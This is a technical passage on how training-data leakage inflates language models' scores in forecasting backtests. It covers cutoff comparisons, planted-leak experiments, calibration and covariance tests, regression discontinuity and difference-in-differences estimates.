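A leaked model passes the comparison if its earlier questions were harder by enough to roughly cancel the benefit of remembering outcomes. Ordinary changes in the mix of questions can do this. The forecaster from the earlier example, who knows only which questions are coin flips and which are rare events with a 5% chance, has an expected Brier score of 0.149 on an equal mix and 0.088 on a set with 20 coin flips and 80 rare events. Suppose the equal mix comes from before the cutoff, the easier set comes from after it, and leakage improves the earlier score by 0.06. The measured scores are then 0.089 and 0.088, so accuracy does not visibly fall after the cutoff.

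Li and colleagues' *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* gives a real example of flat scores. It tested six models on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions, about half of which resolved by the end of 2024 and the rest on or after 30 June 2025. The models saw only the question and had no search tool.

| Model | Training cutoff | Brier score, earlier group | Brier score, later group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | March 2025 | 0.211 | 0.183 |
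| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | 0.196 | 0.186 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.211 | 0.192 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | January 2026 | 0.220 | 0.189 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | October 2023 | 0.231 | 0.210 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | October 2023 | 0.264 | 0.234 |

All six models did slightly worse on the earlier questions, which is the opposite of what memory should cause. Changing the buffer around the cutoff made little difference. With buffers from 0 to 360 days, Opus's score on the later questions stayed between 0.180 and 0.195, and its score on the earlier questions was always a little worse.

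The earlier questions were harder in at least one respect, because their outcomes were more evenly divided between yes and no. A forecaster who always gave the base rate would have scored about 0.233 on them, compared with 0.215 on the later group. This difference of 0.018 is similar to the models' differences, which range from 0.010 to 0.031.

Li and colleagues' breakdown of the Opus scores shows a possible sign of memory. Opus had a resolution of 0.048 on the earlier questions and 0.034 on the later ones, so it was better at separating events that happened from those that didn't in the earlier group. This alone would have improved the earlier score by 0.014, but a more even split between yes and no outcomes worsened that score by 0.018, and poorer calibration worsened it by another 0.011. The difference in resolution could also be due to chance, because the confidence intervals for the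 two groups overlap.

The later group begins before the training cutoffs of three of the four Claude models, so it isn't equally clean for all of them. The overlap is small for Opus 4.6, with only 51 later questions resolved before its cutoff, but large for Sonnet 4.6, with 488 of 1,152 (42%). If Sonnet 4.6 had memorized those outcomes as thoroughly as the earlier ones, the comparison would understate the effect of memorization by 42%. Opus 4.1 provides the fairest test, because its training data ended three months before the later group began.

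### Did the models remember the most popular events?

Li and colleagues found one difference between the groups that they attribute to memory. They divided the questions in each group into thirds by trading volume, a rough measure of how much attention each event received. The table gives the Brier score on the most heavily traded third minus the score on the least traded third. A negative number means the model did better on the most heavily traded questions.

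| Model | Earlier group | Later group | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.026 | +0.019 | 0.045 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.005 | +0.018 | 0.023 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −0.006 | +0.013 | 0.019 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.014 | +0.005 | 0.019 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −0.018 | +0.014 | 0.032 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.022 | 0.000 | −0.022 |

All four Claude models did better on popular events in the earlier group and worse on them in the later group. Memory is a plausible reason, since a model's training data is more likely to include the outcome of a presidential election than that of an obscure market.

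Qwen2.5 32B is a problem for this explanation. Its change is larger than that of three of the Claude models, but Li and colleagues say both groups of questions came after Qwen's October 2023 cutoff. If so, Qwen can't have memorized the outcomes, and something else must have made popular markets relatively harder in the later group. But the earlier group has no stated starting date, and the Polymarket records Li and colleagues drew from go back to 2021, so some of its questions may predate the cutoff. In that case Qwen may have memorized some outcomes too, and it can't serve as a clean comparison.

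The changes are also small for the amount of data. Each third contains about 500 questions. If squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.24, as in the earlier example of a forecaster who always says 80% or 20%, the change has a standard error of about 0.02. Most of the changes in the table are at most 1.5 times that standard error. The agreement among the four Claude models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they answered the same questions and tended to make the same mistakes. The correlation between two Claude models' squared errors averaged 0.53 on the earlier questions and 0.75 on the later ones.

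That rise in correlation could be a sign of memorization, if each model had memorized different outcomes from the earlier period. Li and colleagues explain the later figure more simply, suggesting that the models default to similar cautious forecasts when they haven't memorized the outcomes.

### Why the fall may be small near the cutoff

Some researchers compare only questions close to the cutoff, so that the two groups are as similar as possible. A leaked model can pass this version too.

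News about an event continues to appear for months, and developers need time to collect it. A model's training data may therefore contain little about outcomes from the last few weeks before its cutoff, even if the model recalls older ones well. Some questions about events just after the cutoff, meanwhile, are nearly settled by the cutoff date. Zhang and Stadie give the examples of an election with decisive polls and a lawsuit after closing arguments. A model can answer these correctly using information published before the cutoff. Both effects bring the scores on either side of the cutoff closer together, and trying slightly different cutoff dates does not correct for them.

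A model's memory can also fade in stages, which Pęzik and colleagues attribute to the different phases of training. The fall at any one date is then smaller, so a small fall near the cutoff is compatible with much larger inflation on older questions.

### How rewording can hide or remove memory

The wording of the questions can also determine whether accuracy falls. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Test of Time*, using questions about published research instead of forecasts. They had OpenAI's o4-mini write 1,643 problems based on theorems in mathematics and physics papers from May 2023 to June 2025. Each problem had one correct answer and took at least five steps to solve. Eight models with cutoffs between October 2023 and January 2025 then attempted the problems.

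Accuracy rose by an average of 2.2 percentage points after the cutoffs, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 3.8. The reason is unclear, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that the growing number of papers may include more trivial results, which would make the later problems easier.

They then made fill-in-the-blank questions by removing key terms from the abstracts of 400 of the papers. On these questions, the accuracy of the three models they tested fell by 0.7 to 2.3 points after the cutoff. For three other models, tested on abstracts from an earlier collection of mathematics papers, it fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points. Both kinds of question drew on the same source material, so a researcher who used only the written problems would have found no sign that the models had seen it.

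Most of the study assumes that the models had seen the papers. The developers of the eight models don't publish their training data, and Zhang and colleagues presume that it includes the papers because models commonly train on the website that hosts them. They could confirm this only for a different model, OLMo 2, whose public training data contains 40 of the papers. For each of the 40, they estimated which of 10,000 sampled training documents contributed most to the model's answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the written problems. This suggests that the model relied much less on its memory of a paper when the question didn't repeat the paper's words, though the test was not a before-and-after comparison.

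If so, the lack of a fall on the written problems may correctly indicate that the scores weren't inflated. The models had probably seen the papers, but that didn't help them much with the problems. A comparison of scores can detect contaminated training data only if the contamination helped the model answer.

Two further experiments changed the wording of existing questions. The first used LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated programming contest problems on which GPT-4 and GPT-4o do worse after their cutoffs. When o4-mini rewrote 400 of the problems with new names and values but the same solution, the clear fall disappeared. The second experiment is closer to forecasting because it used multiple-choice questions about dated news events from Wikipedia. Here o4-mini reworded the questions but left the answer options unchanged.

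| Model | Change in accuracy after the cutoff, original wording | Change after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −2.7 points | −0.6 points |
| GPT-4 | −1.0 points | +2.8 points |
| GPT-4o mini | −7.6 points | −5.0 points |

Rewording reduced the fall for all three models, but GPT-4o mini's fall was still about two thirds of its original size. This is likely because many articles describe the same news event in different words, so a model can identify the event from a new description. A contest problem or an abstract is tied more closely to one text. Researchers who use a language model to write or rephrase their forecasting questions may therefore weaken the sign of leakage without removing the leakage itself.

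## What does confidence in surprising outcomes reveal?

A model with leaked information can be confident and right about events that surprised almost everyone at the time. An auditor can look for such forecasts within a single backtest, without comparing questions from before and after the training cutoff. Forecasters without leaked information sometimes predict surprises too, but they also make bold forecasts that turn out wrong.

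### Two meanings of overconfidence

A leaked forecast is overconfident in the sense that it is more extreme than the evidence on the as-of date could justify, yet it turns out right. This differs from ordinary overconfidence, where the probabilities are so extreme that events given 95% happen much less than 95% of the time.

Suppose this evidence justifies a forecast of 70% on each of 100 questions, and 70 of the events happen.

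| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 70% on every question | 0.21 |
| Overconfident, without leakage | 95% on every question | 0.2725 |
| Leaked | 95% for the 70 events that happen, 5% for the other 30 | 0.0025 |

The overconfident forecaster scores 0.0625 (0.25²) worse than the honest one because it exaggerates by 25 points. The leaked model's forecasts are at least 25 points away from 70% on every question, yet its score is almost perfect.

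Without leakage, language models tend to be overconfident. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on 300 Kalshi questions that resolved after all of their training cutoffs. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.227, while the paper gives 0.15 to 0.20 as typical for superforecasters on similar questions. The difference in calibration was more striking, with the models' probabilities much further from the observed frequencies than the 3 to 5 percentage points usual for superforecasters. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li and colleagues summarize research on 300 Kalshi questions as showing that frontier models are systematically overconfident and mostly do worse than the base rate.

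A language model that makes bold forecasts should therefore be wrong fairly often. If its bold forecasts in a backtest are almost never wrong, something other than ordinary overconfidence explains them.

### How partial recall moves a forecast

In the model of leakage that Zhang and Stadie use, the honest forecast moves part of the way towards the outcome. Let $h$ be the honest forecast and $w$ the fraction of the distance that it moves. With $y$ again standing for the outcome, the leaked forecast is

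$$p = (1-w)h + wy.$$

With $w = 0$ the model uses no leaked information, and with $w = 1$ it gives the outcome with certainty. Evidence leakage corresponds to values of $w$ between 0 and 1.

Subtracting the outcome from both sides gives $p - y = (1-w)(h-y)$, so the error shrinks by the factor $1-w$. Write $b_0 = (h-y)^2$ for the honest forecast's Brier score on the question. The leaked forecast scores $(1-w)^2 b_0$, and the saving is

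$$b_0 - (1-w)^2 b_0 = b_0\,w(2-w).$$

The factor $w(2-w)$ rises steeply at first. A model that moves its forecast 30% of the way to the outcome gets 51% of the reduction in Brier score that full recall would give, and one that moves halfway gets 75%. The Brier score squares the error, so the first part of any correction lowers the score the most.

The other factor, $b_0$, depends on how wrong the honest forecast was. The table shows three events that all happened, with $w = 0.5$.

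| Honest forecast | Honest score, $b_0$ | Leaked forecast | Leaked score | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 55% | 0.2025 | 0.6075 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 75% | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 95% | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |

The same degree of recall improves the score 81 times as much on the event given 10% as on the event given 90%. The leaked forecast that improves most is 55%, the least confident of the three. A reader wouldn't recognize it as a sign of memory without knowing that the event had looked very unlikely. An auditor should therefore look for large departures from the crowd as well as probabilities near 0% or 100%.

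A few surprises can account for most of the inflation in a backtest. Suppose ten events each have a leak-free forecast of 10%, and one of them happens. With $w = 0.5$, leakage lowers the squared error by 0.6075 on that event and by 0.0075 on each of the other nine, so that one event accounts for 90% of the total reduction.

The formula doesn't cover leaked information that misleads, but it is otherwise not very restrictive, since any forecast between the one made without leakage and the outcome corresponds to some value of $w$. This value can vary by question. Zhang and Stadie suggest that it depends on whether the model absorbed the relevant fact, whether it uses the fact when answering, and whether the fact is the outcome or only evidence about it. A surprising result that hardly anyone reported may therefore add little to the score.

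### Planted leaks on easy and hard questions

Zhang and Stadie tested the formula by deliberately leaking outcomes to a model. They trained two copies of the model on matching documents about forecasting questions, but only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. The difference between the two copies' Brier scores directly measures inflation.

They sorted the questions into fifths by the clean copy's error. When 64 documents per question had given away the outcome, inflation rose from 0.010 in the easiest fifth to 0.128 in the hardest. For the formula's predictions, they estimated $w$ from how far the leaked copy's probabilities had moved, without using the score differences they wanted to predict. The estimate was 0.42 with 64 documents.

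The formula's predictions were within the margin of error for three of the five groups. In the second-easiest fifth, it predicted an inflation of 0.029, below the measured 0.035. In the hardest fifth, it predicted more than twice the measured inflation, which corresponds to a $w$ of only 0.16, compared with about 0.5 in the three easiest fifths. The leaked copy evidently relied less on the leaked information when the clean copy was badly wrong. An auditor who applied one value of $w$ to every question would therefore overestimate the inflation on the hardest ones.

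Part of the rise from easy to hard questions is arithmetic, because memory can't remove more error than the clean copy makes, and on easy questions that error is tiny. Sorting by the clean copy's error, which is known only after the outcome, can also exaggerate the inflation in the top group, because that group collects the questions on which the clean copy was unlucky. Zhang and Stadie therefore sorted the questions again by the crowd's uncertainty, $c(1-c)$, which is fixed before the outcome. The table shows the results for 64 documents per question.

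| Crowd's uncertainty | Measured inflation | Predicted inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 0.068 | 0.054 |
| Middle third | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Highest third | 0.053 | 0.127 |

Zhang and Stadie consider their conclusion unchanged, since the formula again fits the easier groups and overpredicts in the hardest. But inflation no longer rises with difficulty. With 16 documents per question, it was −0.001 in the most uncertain third, against a predicted 0.125. The experiment is good evidence that inflation is largest where the honest forecast turned out to be badly wrong, but it does not show that questions which look uncertain beforehand are the most inflated. It also involved only one base model, which learned the outcomes in additional training after its main training.

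### Why a leaked model can look cautious

A calibration chart plots the probabilities a forecaster gave to events against the share of those events that happened. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) gives the usual rule that an S-shaped trend indicates underconfidence and a Z-shaped trend indicates overconfidence.

Partial recall produces the S shape. Suppose the honest forecast is 20% on each of 100 questions, 20 of the events happen, and $w$ is 0.5. The model then forecasts 60% for the events that happen and 10% for the others. On the chart, all the events given 60% happened and none of those given 10% did. The model therefore appears underconfident, although its forecasts were far more confident than the evidence allowed.

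The effect follows from a known result about averaging forecasts. The outcome, written as 1 or 0, counts as a perfectly calibrated forecast, so a leaked forecast is a weighted average of two calibrated ones. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) reviews and extends proofs that averaging different calibrated forecasts with fixed weights gives an uncalibrated one. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) shows that the average is always underconfident and that this error grows as the forecasts disagree more.

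This also means that underconfidence is no proof of leakage, because many honest systems average several models' forecasts. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of half a century of research, warns that such averages can be underconfident even when every forecaster is well calibrated. Suppose two forecasters have independent evidence about an event with a base rate of 50%, and each concludes that its probability is 80%. Their average is 80%, but the two pieces of evidence together justify 94%, because

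$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.8}{0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2} = 0.94.$$

Leakage and ordinary overconfidence can also cancel out on the calibration chart. For example, a model might give 90% to 100 events. 50 of them happened, and their outcomes were in its training data. The model is overconfident about the other 50, of which 40 happen. In total, 90 of the 100 events happen, so the chart shows perfect calibration at 90%.

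### Honest forecasters also gain when the crowd is wrong

Leakage improves scores most on questions with surprising outcomes, so an auditor might sort the questions by the crowd's error, $(c-y)^2$, and check whether the model's gains are concentrated where that error is largest. Zhang and Stadie simulated this with a $w$ of 0.5 and measured how much more leaked forecasters gained than clean ones. The average differences were 0.018, 0.041, 0.083 and 0.174, from the quarter of questions with the smallest crowd errors to the quarter with the largest. The simulation generated its leaks with the same formula, so it confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that real leakage behaves this way.

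Those figures also depend on a comparison with a clean forecaster. Without one, the pattern is ambiguous, because anyone who disagrees with the crowd tends to gain where the crowd was most wrong. If the crowd gave 10% to an event that happened, every higher forecast scores better, whatever the reason for it.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, show how misleading it can be to judge forecasts only on extreme outcomes. They simulated 10,000 observations and compared the best possible forecast with one that was always 2.5 units higher. Over all observations, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the best forecast and 6.96 for the higher one. On the largest 5% of observations, however, the higher forecast had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. Someone who judges forecasters only after a disaster will likewise favour those who always predict disaster. Lerch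 and colleagues mention the economists who gained a reputation for foresight after the financial crisis of 2007–08.

The same thing happens with probabilities. In the table, the crowd gives 20% to each of 100 events and 20 of them happen, as in the earlier invented backtest. Three new forecasters answer the same questions:

- The well-informed forecaster is honest and calibrated. It gives 50% to 20 events, half of which happen, and 12.5% to the other 80, of which 10 happen.
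- The reckless forecaster gives 50% to everything.
- The leaked model starts from the crowd's 20% and moves halfway to each outcome.

| | Well-informed | Reckless | Leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain on the 20 events that happened | 0.132 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Average gain on the 80 that did not | −0.005 | −0.21 | 0.03 |
| Average gain over all 100 | 0.0225 | −0.09 | 0.12 |
| Forecasts at least 30 points above the crowd | 20 | 100 | 20 |
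| How many of those failed | 10 | 80 | 0 |

All three do far better on the events that surprised the crowd. The well-informed forecaster's overall gain is close to the best live result on ForecastBench, and all of that gain comes from the surprises. An auditor who looked only at the first row would suspect an honest forecaster and find the reckless one almost as suspicious as the leaked model.

The last row distinguishes the leaked model from the well-informed forecaster. The well-informed forecaster gave its bold forecasts a 50% chance, and half of them failed, as expected. The leaked model made just as many bold forecasts, at 60%, and all 20 events happened. If those forecasts had been calibrated, this would happen only about 4 times in 100,000.

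### Counting the bold forecasts that failed

The count avoids the forecaster's dilemma because it selects questions by what the model forecast and not by what happened. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends this in general, after showing that even a simple separation of forecasts by outcome biases the evaluation. The procedure has three steps:

1. Before looking at the outcomes, decide how far from the crowd a forecast must be to count as bold, for example 30 percentage points.
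2. Find every forecast that far from the crowd in either direction. A forecast above the crowd's fails if the event doesn't happen, and one below it fails if the event does.
3. Compare the number of failures with the number that the model's own probabilities imply. For forecasts above the crowd's, this is the sum of $1-p$. For those below, it is the sum of $p$.

Thirty calibrated forecasts of 90% should produce about three failures. If the events are independent, the chance of no failures is $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%. The more confident the forecasts, the more of them an auditor needs before a perfect record is surprising.

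| Probability given to each event | Forecasts needed before a perfect record has less than a 5% chance |
|---|---|
| 80% | 14 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |

A model with full recall can therefore pass this comparison easily. Thirty calibrated forecasts of 99% all come true 74% of the time. In that case, the number of bold forecasts is the suspicious sign. The best live result on ForecastBench is a gain of 0.022. An ideal forecaster with that gain could differ from the market price by 75 points or more on at most 4% of questions, because its gain equals its mean squared disagreement with the market, and 0.04 × 0.75² is 0.0225. If a model in a backtest gives 95% to events priced at 20% on a tenth of the questions, and is nearly always right, its performance is far beyond what any system has achieved live.

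A low number of failures can have causes other than date leakage. One is averaging the forecasts of several models, even if none of them has leakage. In the example of two forecasters with independent evidence, events given 80% happen 94% of the time, so the chance that 14 such forecasts all come true is 43%, not the 4% that the stated probabilities imply. Other possible causes are out-of-date market prices and luck on a single event that settles many of the questions.

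A backtest is also easier to interpret if we know how often the same model's bold forecasts fail on live questions. A backtest with no such failures is harder to explain if the model is usually overconfident than if it is cautious. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting the logarithmic score beside the Brier score and calibration. The logarithmic score penalizes a forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so the penalty for a 99% forecast is 4.6 if it fails and 0.01 if it succeeds. Even a few failures of this kind would make a backtest's logarithmic score conspicuously poor.

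When a model confidently predicts surprising outcomes and is sometimes wrong, the errors are evidence against widespread recall of outcomes, but they can't rule out leakage on some questions. The model may remember some outcomes and guess at others, sometimes wrongly.

### Comparing forecasts with their remaining errors

Another test uses all the forecasts, not only the bold ones, and measures the covariance between the forecast $p$ and the error $y-p$. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be above their averages together, and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. For a calibrated forecaster it is zero, because the errors average zero at every forecast level. With partial recall it is positive, as in the example with forecasts of 60% and 10%, where the higher forecasts were still too low and the lower ones still too high.

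Zhang and Stadie derive its size under three assumptions: the honest forecast equals the crowd's forecast $c$, the crowd is calibrated, and $w$ is the same for every question. Then $p = (1-w)c + wy$ and $y-p = (1-w)(y-c)$, so

$$\operatorname{Cov}(p,\,y-p) = (1-w)\big[(1-w)\operatorname{Cov}(c,\,y-c) + w\operatorname{Cov}(y,\,y-c)\big].$$

The first covariance in the brackets is zero because the crowd is calibrated. The second equals the average squared error of a calibrated crowd, which is $E[c(1-c)]$. This leaves

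$$\operatorname{Cov}(p,\,y-p) = w(1-w)\,E[c(1-c)].$$

The table applies the formula to questions on which the crowd always says 20%, so that $c(1-c)$ is 0.16.

| Fraction recalled, $w$ | Inflation of the Brier score | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0 |

The covariance is largest at half recall and vanishes at full recall, because a model that always gives the outcome with certainty has no error that could vary with its forecasts. The test therefore can't distinguish full recall from no leakage, so an auditor has to pair it with a measure that rises with $w$, such as an independent estimate of the inflation.

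The test measures underconfidence. When the average forecast matches the base rate, the covariance is half the difference between the Brier score expected if the forecasts were calibrated and the actual score. At $w = 0.5$ the two scores are 0.12 and 0.04, and half the difference is 0.04, as in the table. Averaging several forecasters can also produce a positive covariance, even without leakage.

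Ordinary overconfidence has the opposite effect. Suppose a model gives 90% to half the events and 10% to the rest, when the correct probabilities are 70% and 30%. Each forecast is 20 points too extreme, which gives a covariance of −0.08. That is twice the size of the largest positive value in the table, so the raw covariance of an overconfident model can be negative even with substantial leakage.

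An auditor has to correct the overconfidence first, using questions that cannot have leaked. Zhang and Stadie did this by dividing each forecast's log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by a constant called the temperature. For the open-weight model Qwen3.5, the best temperature was about 8, the highest value they allowed, so the true distortion may be greater. Dividing the log-odds by 8 turns a 99% forecast into 64% and a 90% forecast into 57%.

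Sensitivity to wording also lowers the covariance. If a chance feature of the wording raises $p$, it lowers $y-p$ by the same amount. Zhang and Stadie reduced this effect by asking each question in several ways and averaging the answers.

They then tried the test on two copies of the model, one clean and one with planted leaks. The raw covariance was negative for both copies, whether or not the questions had leaked. After correcting for overconfidence and subtracting the clean copy's covariance from the leaked copy's, they got 0.0069 on the leaked questions, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.0035 to 0.0107. On questions with no planted documents, the result was −0.0057, which could be due to chance. The test detected the planted leakage, but only by comparison with a clean copy of the same model, which an auditor of a commercial model is unlikely to have.

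The test was less successful on real data. Zhang and Stadie asked Qwen3.5 about 560 questions, half from a period when leakage was possible and half from a clean period, and worded each question in eight ways. They corrected the forecasts for overconfidence with two standard methods and decided in advance that the result had to hold under both. With Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve to the forecasts, the covariance was 0.0100 higher on the suspect questions than on the clean ones, with an interval of 0.0018 to 0.0148. With isotonic regression, which fits a rising series of steps, it was 0.0058 higher, with an interval of −0.0120 to 0.0123, which includes zero. Because the result depended on the correction used, Zhang and Stadie treat the evidence of leakage as suggestive only.

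## Which comparisons can measure the inflation?

Estimating a backtest's inflation requires information from outside its own records. Two methods that social scientists use to study the effects of policies can provide an estimate. The first uses the exact training cutoff date, and the second uses another model whose training data can't include the outcomes. Zhang and Stadie adapted both methods to backtests and tested them on models with known leaks before applying them to commercial models.

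### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

*Regression discontinuity* is a way of finding a sudden change at a known threshold. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) gives the example of a power plant that installs pollution filters. Researchers fit one line to the pollution readings before the installation and another to those after it. If the filters worked at once, the second line starts below where the first ends.

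In a backtest, the threshold is the training cutoff, and the auditor fits the lines to the model's squared errors, ordered by resolution date. A sudden rise in error at the cutoff is a sign of leakage, because the model's legitimate knowledge becomes outdated gradually, while its memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff.

Suppose a model's Brier score without leakage would worsen by 0.01 a month throughout the backtest, and leakage improves the score by 0.06 on every question that resolved before the cutoff.

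| Months from the cutoff | −5 | −3 | −1 | +1 | +3 | +5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest Brier score | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Measured Brier score | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

The auditor sees only the bottom row and proceeds as follows:

1. Fit a line to the three scores from before the cutoff and extend it to the cutoff, where it reaches 0.12.
2. Fit a line to the three later scores and extend it back to the cutoff, where it reaches 0.18.
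3. Subtract the first value from the second. The jump is 0.06, which equals the inflation.

The ordinary before-and-after comparison would give 0.21 − 0.09 = 0.12, twice the true inflation, because it also counts six months of gradual decline.

The jump measures the inflation only for questions that resolved just before the cutoff. The auditor can estimate it for older questions by extending the later line further back. Five months before the cutoff, that line is at 0.13 and the measured score is 0.07, so the estimated inflation is again 0.06. This estimate is correct only if scores without leakage would have followed the same straight line on both sides of the cutoff, which nobody can observe.

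For real models, Zhang and Stadie mostly use a simpler calculation, which compares the average score in the 90 days before the cutoff with the average in the 90 days after. In the example this would give 0.09, because the average dates of the two groups are three months apart and the honest score worsens by 0.03 in that time. A short window leaves fewer questions and limits this error without removing it, so the auditor also has to check for a trend inside the window.

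### What else can create or hide a jump

The method assumes that nothing else relevant changes abruptly at the cutoff, which *The Regression Discontinuity Design* (2019) describes as the standard condition for all such studies. A backtest could violate this assumption if, for example, the researchers began taking questions from a different website in the month of the cutoff. *Correcting invalid regression discontinuity designs with multiple time period data* (Leventer and Nevo, 2024) studies the similar case of two policies that start at the same threshold, and shows how data from several periods can help separate them.

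The stated cutoff date can also be wrong for a particular subject. Arunkumar and colleagues searched the public training data of the language model OLMo 2 for passages from the US Federal Reserve's statements and minutes. The latest passages they found dated from 2 November 2022, a year before the model's stated cutoff. An auditor testing the model with questions about interest rates would therefore look for the jump at the wrong date.

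Even with the right cutoff date, the jump can be smaller than the inflation on older questions if the training data contains little about the last few weeks before the cutoff.

Three checks help:

- **False cutoff dates.** The auditor repeats the calculation at dates when no cutoff occurred. Jumps of similar size at those dates mean that something other than leakage can produce them.
- **Different windows.** The result shouldn't depend on whether the auditor uses 60, 90 or 120 days.
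- **A shifted cutoff.** Moving the assumed cutoff away from the true one mixes the two groups and should shrink the jump by a predictable amount. With 90-day windows and evenly spread questions, a shift of 30 days in either direction should remove a third of it.

### Subtracting the change in a clean control

The second method, *difference-in-differences*, compares the suspect model with a *clean control*, a model that can't have seen any of the outcomes in the backtest. Both models answer the same questions, and the auditor calculates how much each one's Brier score worsens after the suspect model's cutoff.

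| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Clean control | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Difference between the changes | | | 0.06 |

Leakage can't affect the control, so its decline of 0.04 must come from harder questions or staler knowledge. If the suspect model would have declined by the same amount without leakage, the remaining 0.06 of its decline is inflation. In the notation of the before-and-after comparison, the suspect model's change is $I + (H_{\text{after}} - H_{\text{before}})$, and the control's change is an estimate of the part in brackets.

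The control has to respond to time in the same way as the suspect model, but it can be a worse forecaster, because a constant difference in ability cancels out. The auditor must also give the two periods the same mix of questions, reweighting them if necessary, because a change in the mix could affect the two models differently.

A poor choice of control can produce almost any answer. The suspect model's scores are the same in each row below.

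| Control | Before | After | Control's change | Estimated inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and well matched | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Too weak to benefit from recent knowledge | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Remembers some of the earlier outcomes | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

It is hard to find a control that is both clean and well matched. A clean control's training cutoff must fall before the earliest outcome, so its knowledge is older than the suspect model's throughout the period and may go stale at a different rate. Zhang and Stadie similarly object that retraining a model on older text would leave it too outdated to stand in for the suspect model.

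An auditor can't fully test whether the two models would have declined equally, because leakage has already affected the suspect model's earlier scores. The auditor can partly test this by checking two things. The difference between the models' scores should stay constant over time on questions that are clean for both, and the method should give about zero at false cutoff dates. If there are several suitable controls, the auditor can repeat the calculation with each and treat the spread of the results as part of the uncertainty.

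Even two versions of the same model can differ in more than the outcomes they have seen. *Agent Verifiers in Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) proposes a test that tries to account for this in encoders, programs that turn text into numbers. The test compares encoders from before and after an earthquake, using Wikipedia pages from before the disaster for cities that were hit and similar cities that weren't. Leakage should move the cities that were hit closer to disaster-related words, more than it moves the others. The unaffected cities help account for general changes between versions, but the paper still treats the evidence as observational, because a newer encoder's training data differs in more than its coverage of the earthquake.

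### Planting leaks in one of two copies

Zhang and Stadie's experiment with planted leaks avoids this problem because they made both models themselves. They trained two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base further on the same 95 million tokens (words or parts of words) of general text. They mixed in short documents about forecasting questions that had resolved before April 2026, the experiment's artificial cutoff. Both copies received the same documents in the same positions, but one copy's documents had the outcomes removed.

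A language model wrote the documents as news articles, encyclopedia entries and analysts' notes. A second model checked that it could answer each question from the version that included the outcome but not from the version that omitted it. Zhang and Stadie left out questions that the original model already answered confidently and correctly, leaving 988 of 1,103. They then randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 copies of its document.

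Inflation, measured as the difference between the two copies' Brier scores, was −0.003 on questions with no documents, which is indistinguishable from zero. It rose with every increase in exposure, to about 0.01 with one document, about 0.04 with 16 and 0.063 with 64. The number of documents for each question was assigned at random, so differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain the rise.

On the topics of the planted documents, the copy without outcomes also had a Brier score 0.036 better than the original model's. The experiment therefore included legitimate new knowledge as well as leakage. The next test was whether an auditor who knew nothing about the planted documents could tell the two apart.

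| Gain over the crowd before April 2026 minus gain after | Copy with outcomes | Copy without outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 0.053 | 0.001 |
| Questions within 90 days of the cutoff | 0.052 | 0.012 |

The copy with outcomes had a significant jump at the artificial cutoff and none at a false cutoff 120 days earlier. The other copy had no significant jump. But the ordinary before-and-after comparison in the first row separated the copies just as well. The experiment shows that the jump can detect leakage, but it doesn't show that the jump works better than the ordinary comparison when recency is strong.

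Zhang and Stadie reanalysed published results from Hubble for evidence from a model's main training. Hubble is a set of models whose developers inserted test questions and answers into the training data of one version but not the other. Accuracy rose by 1 percentage point when a question appeared once, 21 points when it appeared 16 times and 40 points at 256 times. Hubble's questions test general knowledge and reasoning rather than forecasting, so these results don't measure the effect of recency.

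### Why the jump was twice the average inflation

The planted outcomes improved the Brier score by 0.024, averaged over all 988 questions. The jump of 0.052 was about twice as large, mainly because learning the outcomes also changed the model's answers to other questions.

The outcome was "no" in 83% of the planted cases, and the copy that learned these outcomes became more likely to answer "no" in general. On average, it gave "yes" a probability 9 or 10 points lower than the other copy did, even for later questions that none of the documents covered.

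This habit did little harm before the cutoff, when about 18% of the questions resolved "yes", compared with 35.5% afterward. Lowering a forecast from 30% to 20% adds 0.15 to the squared error if the event happens and removes 0.05 if it doesn't. It therefore improves the average score by 0.014 when 18% of events happen and worsens it by 0.021 when 35.5% do. In the experiment, the lower forecasts worsened the model's average score by 0.028 after the cutoff.

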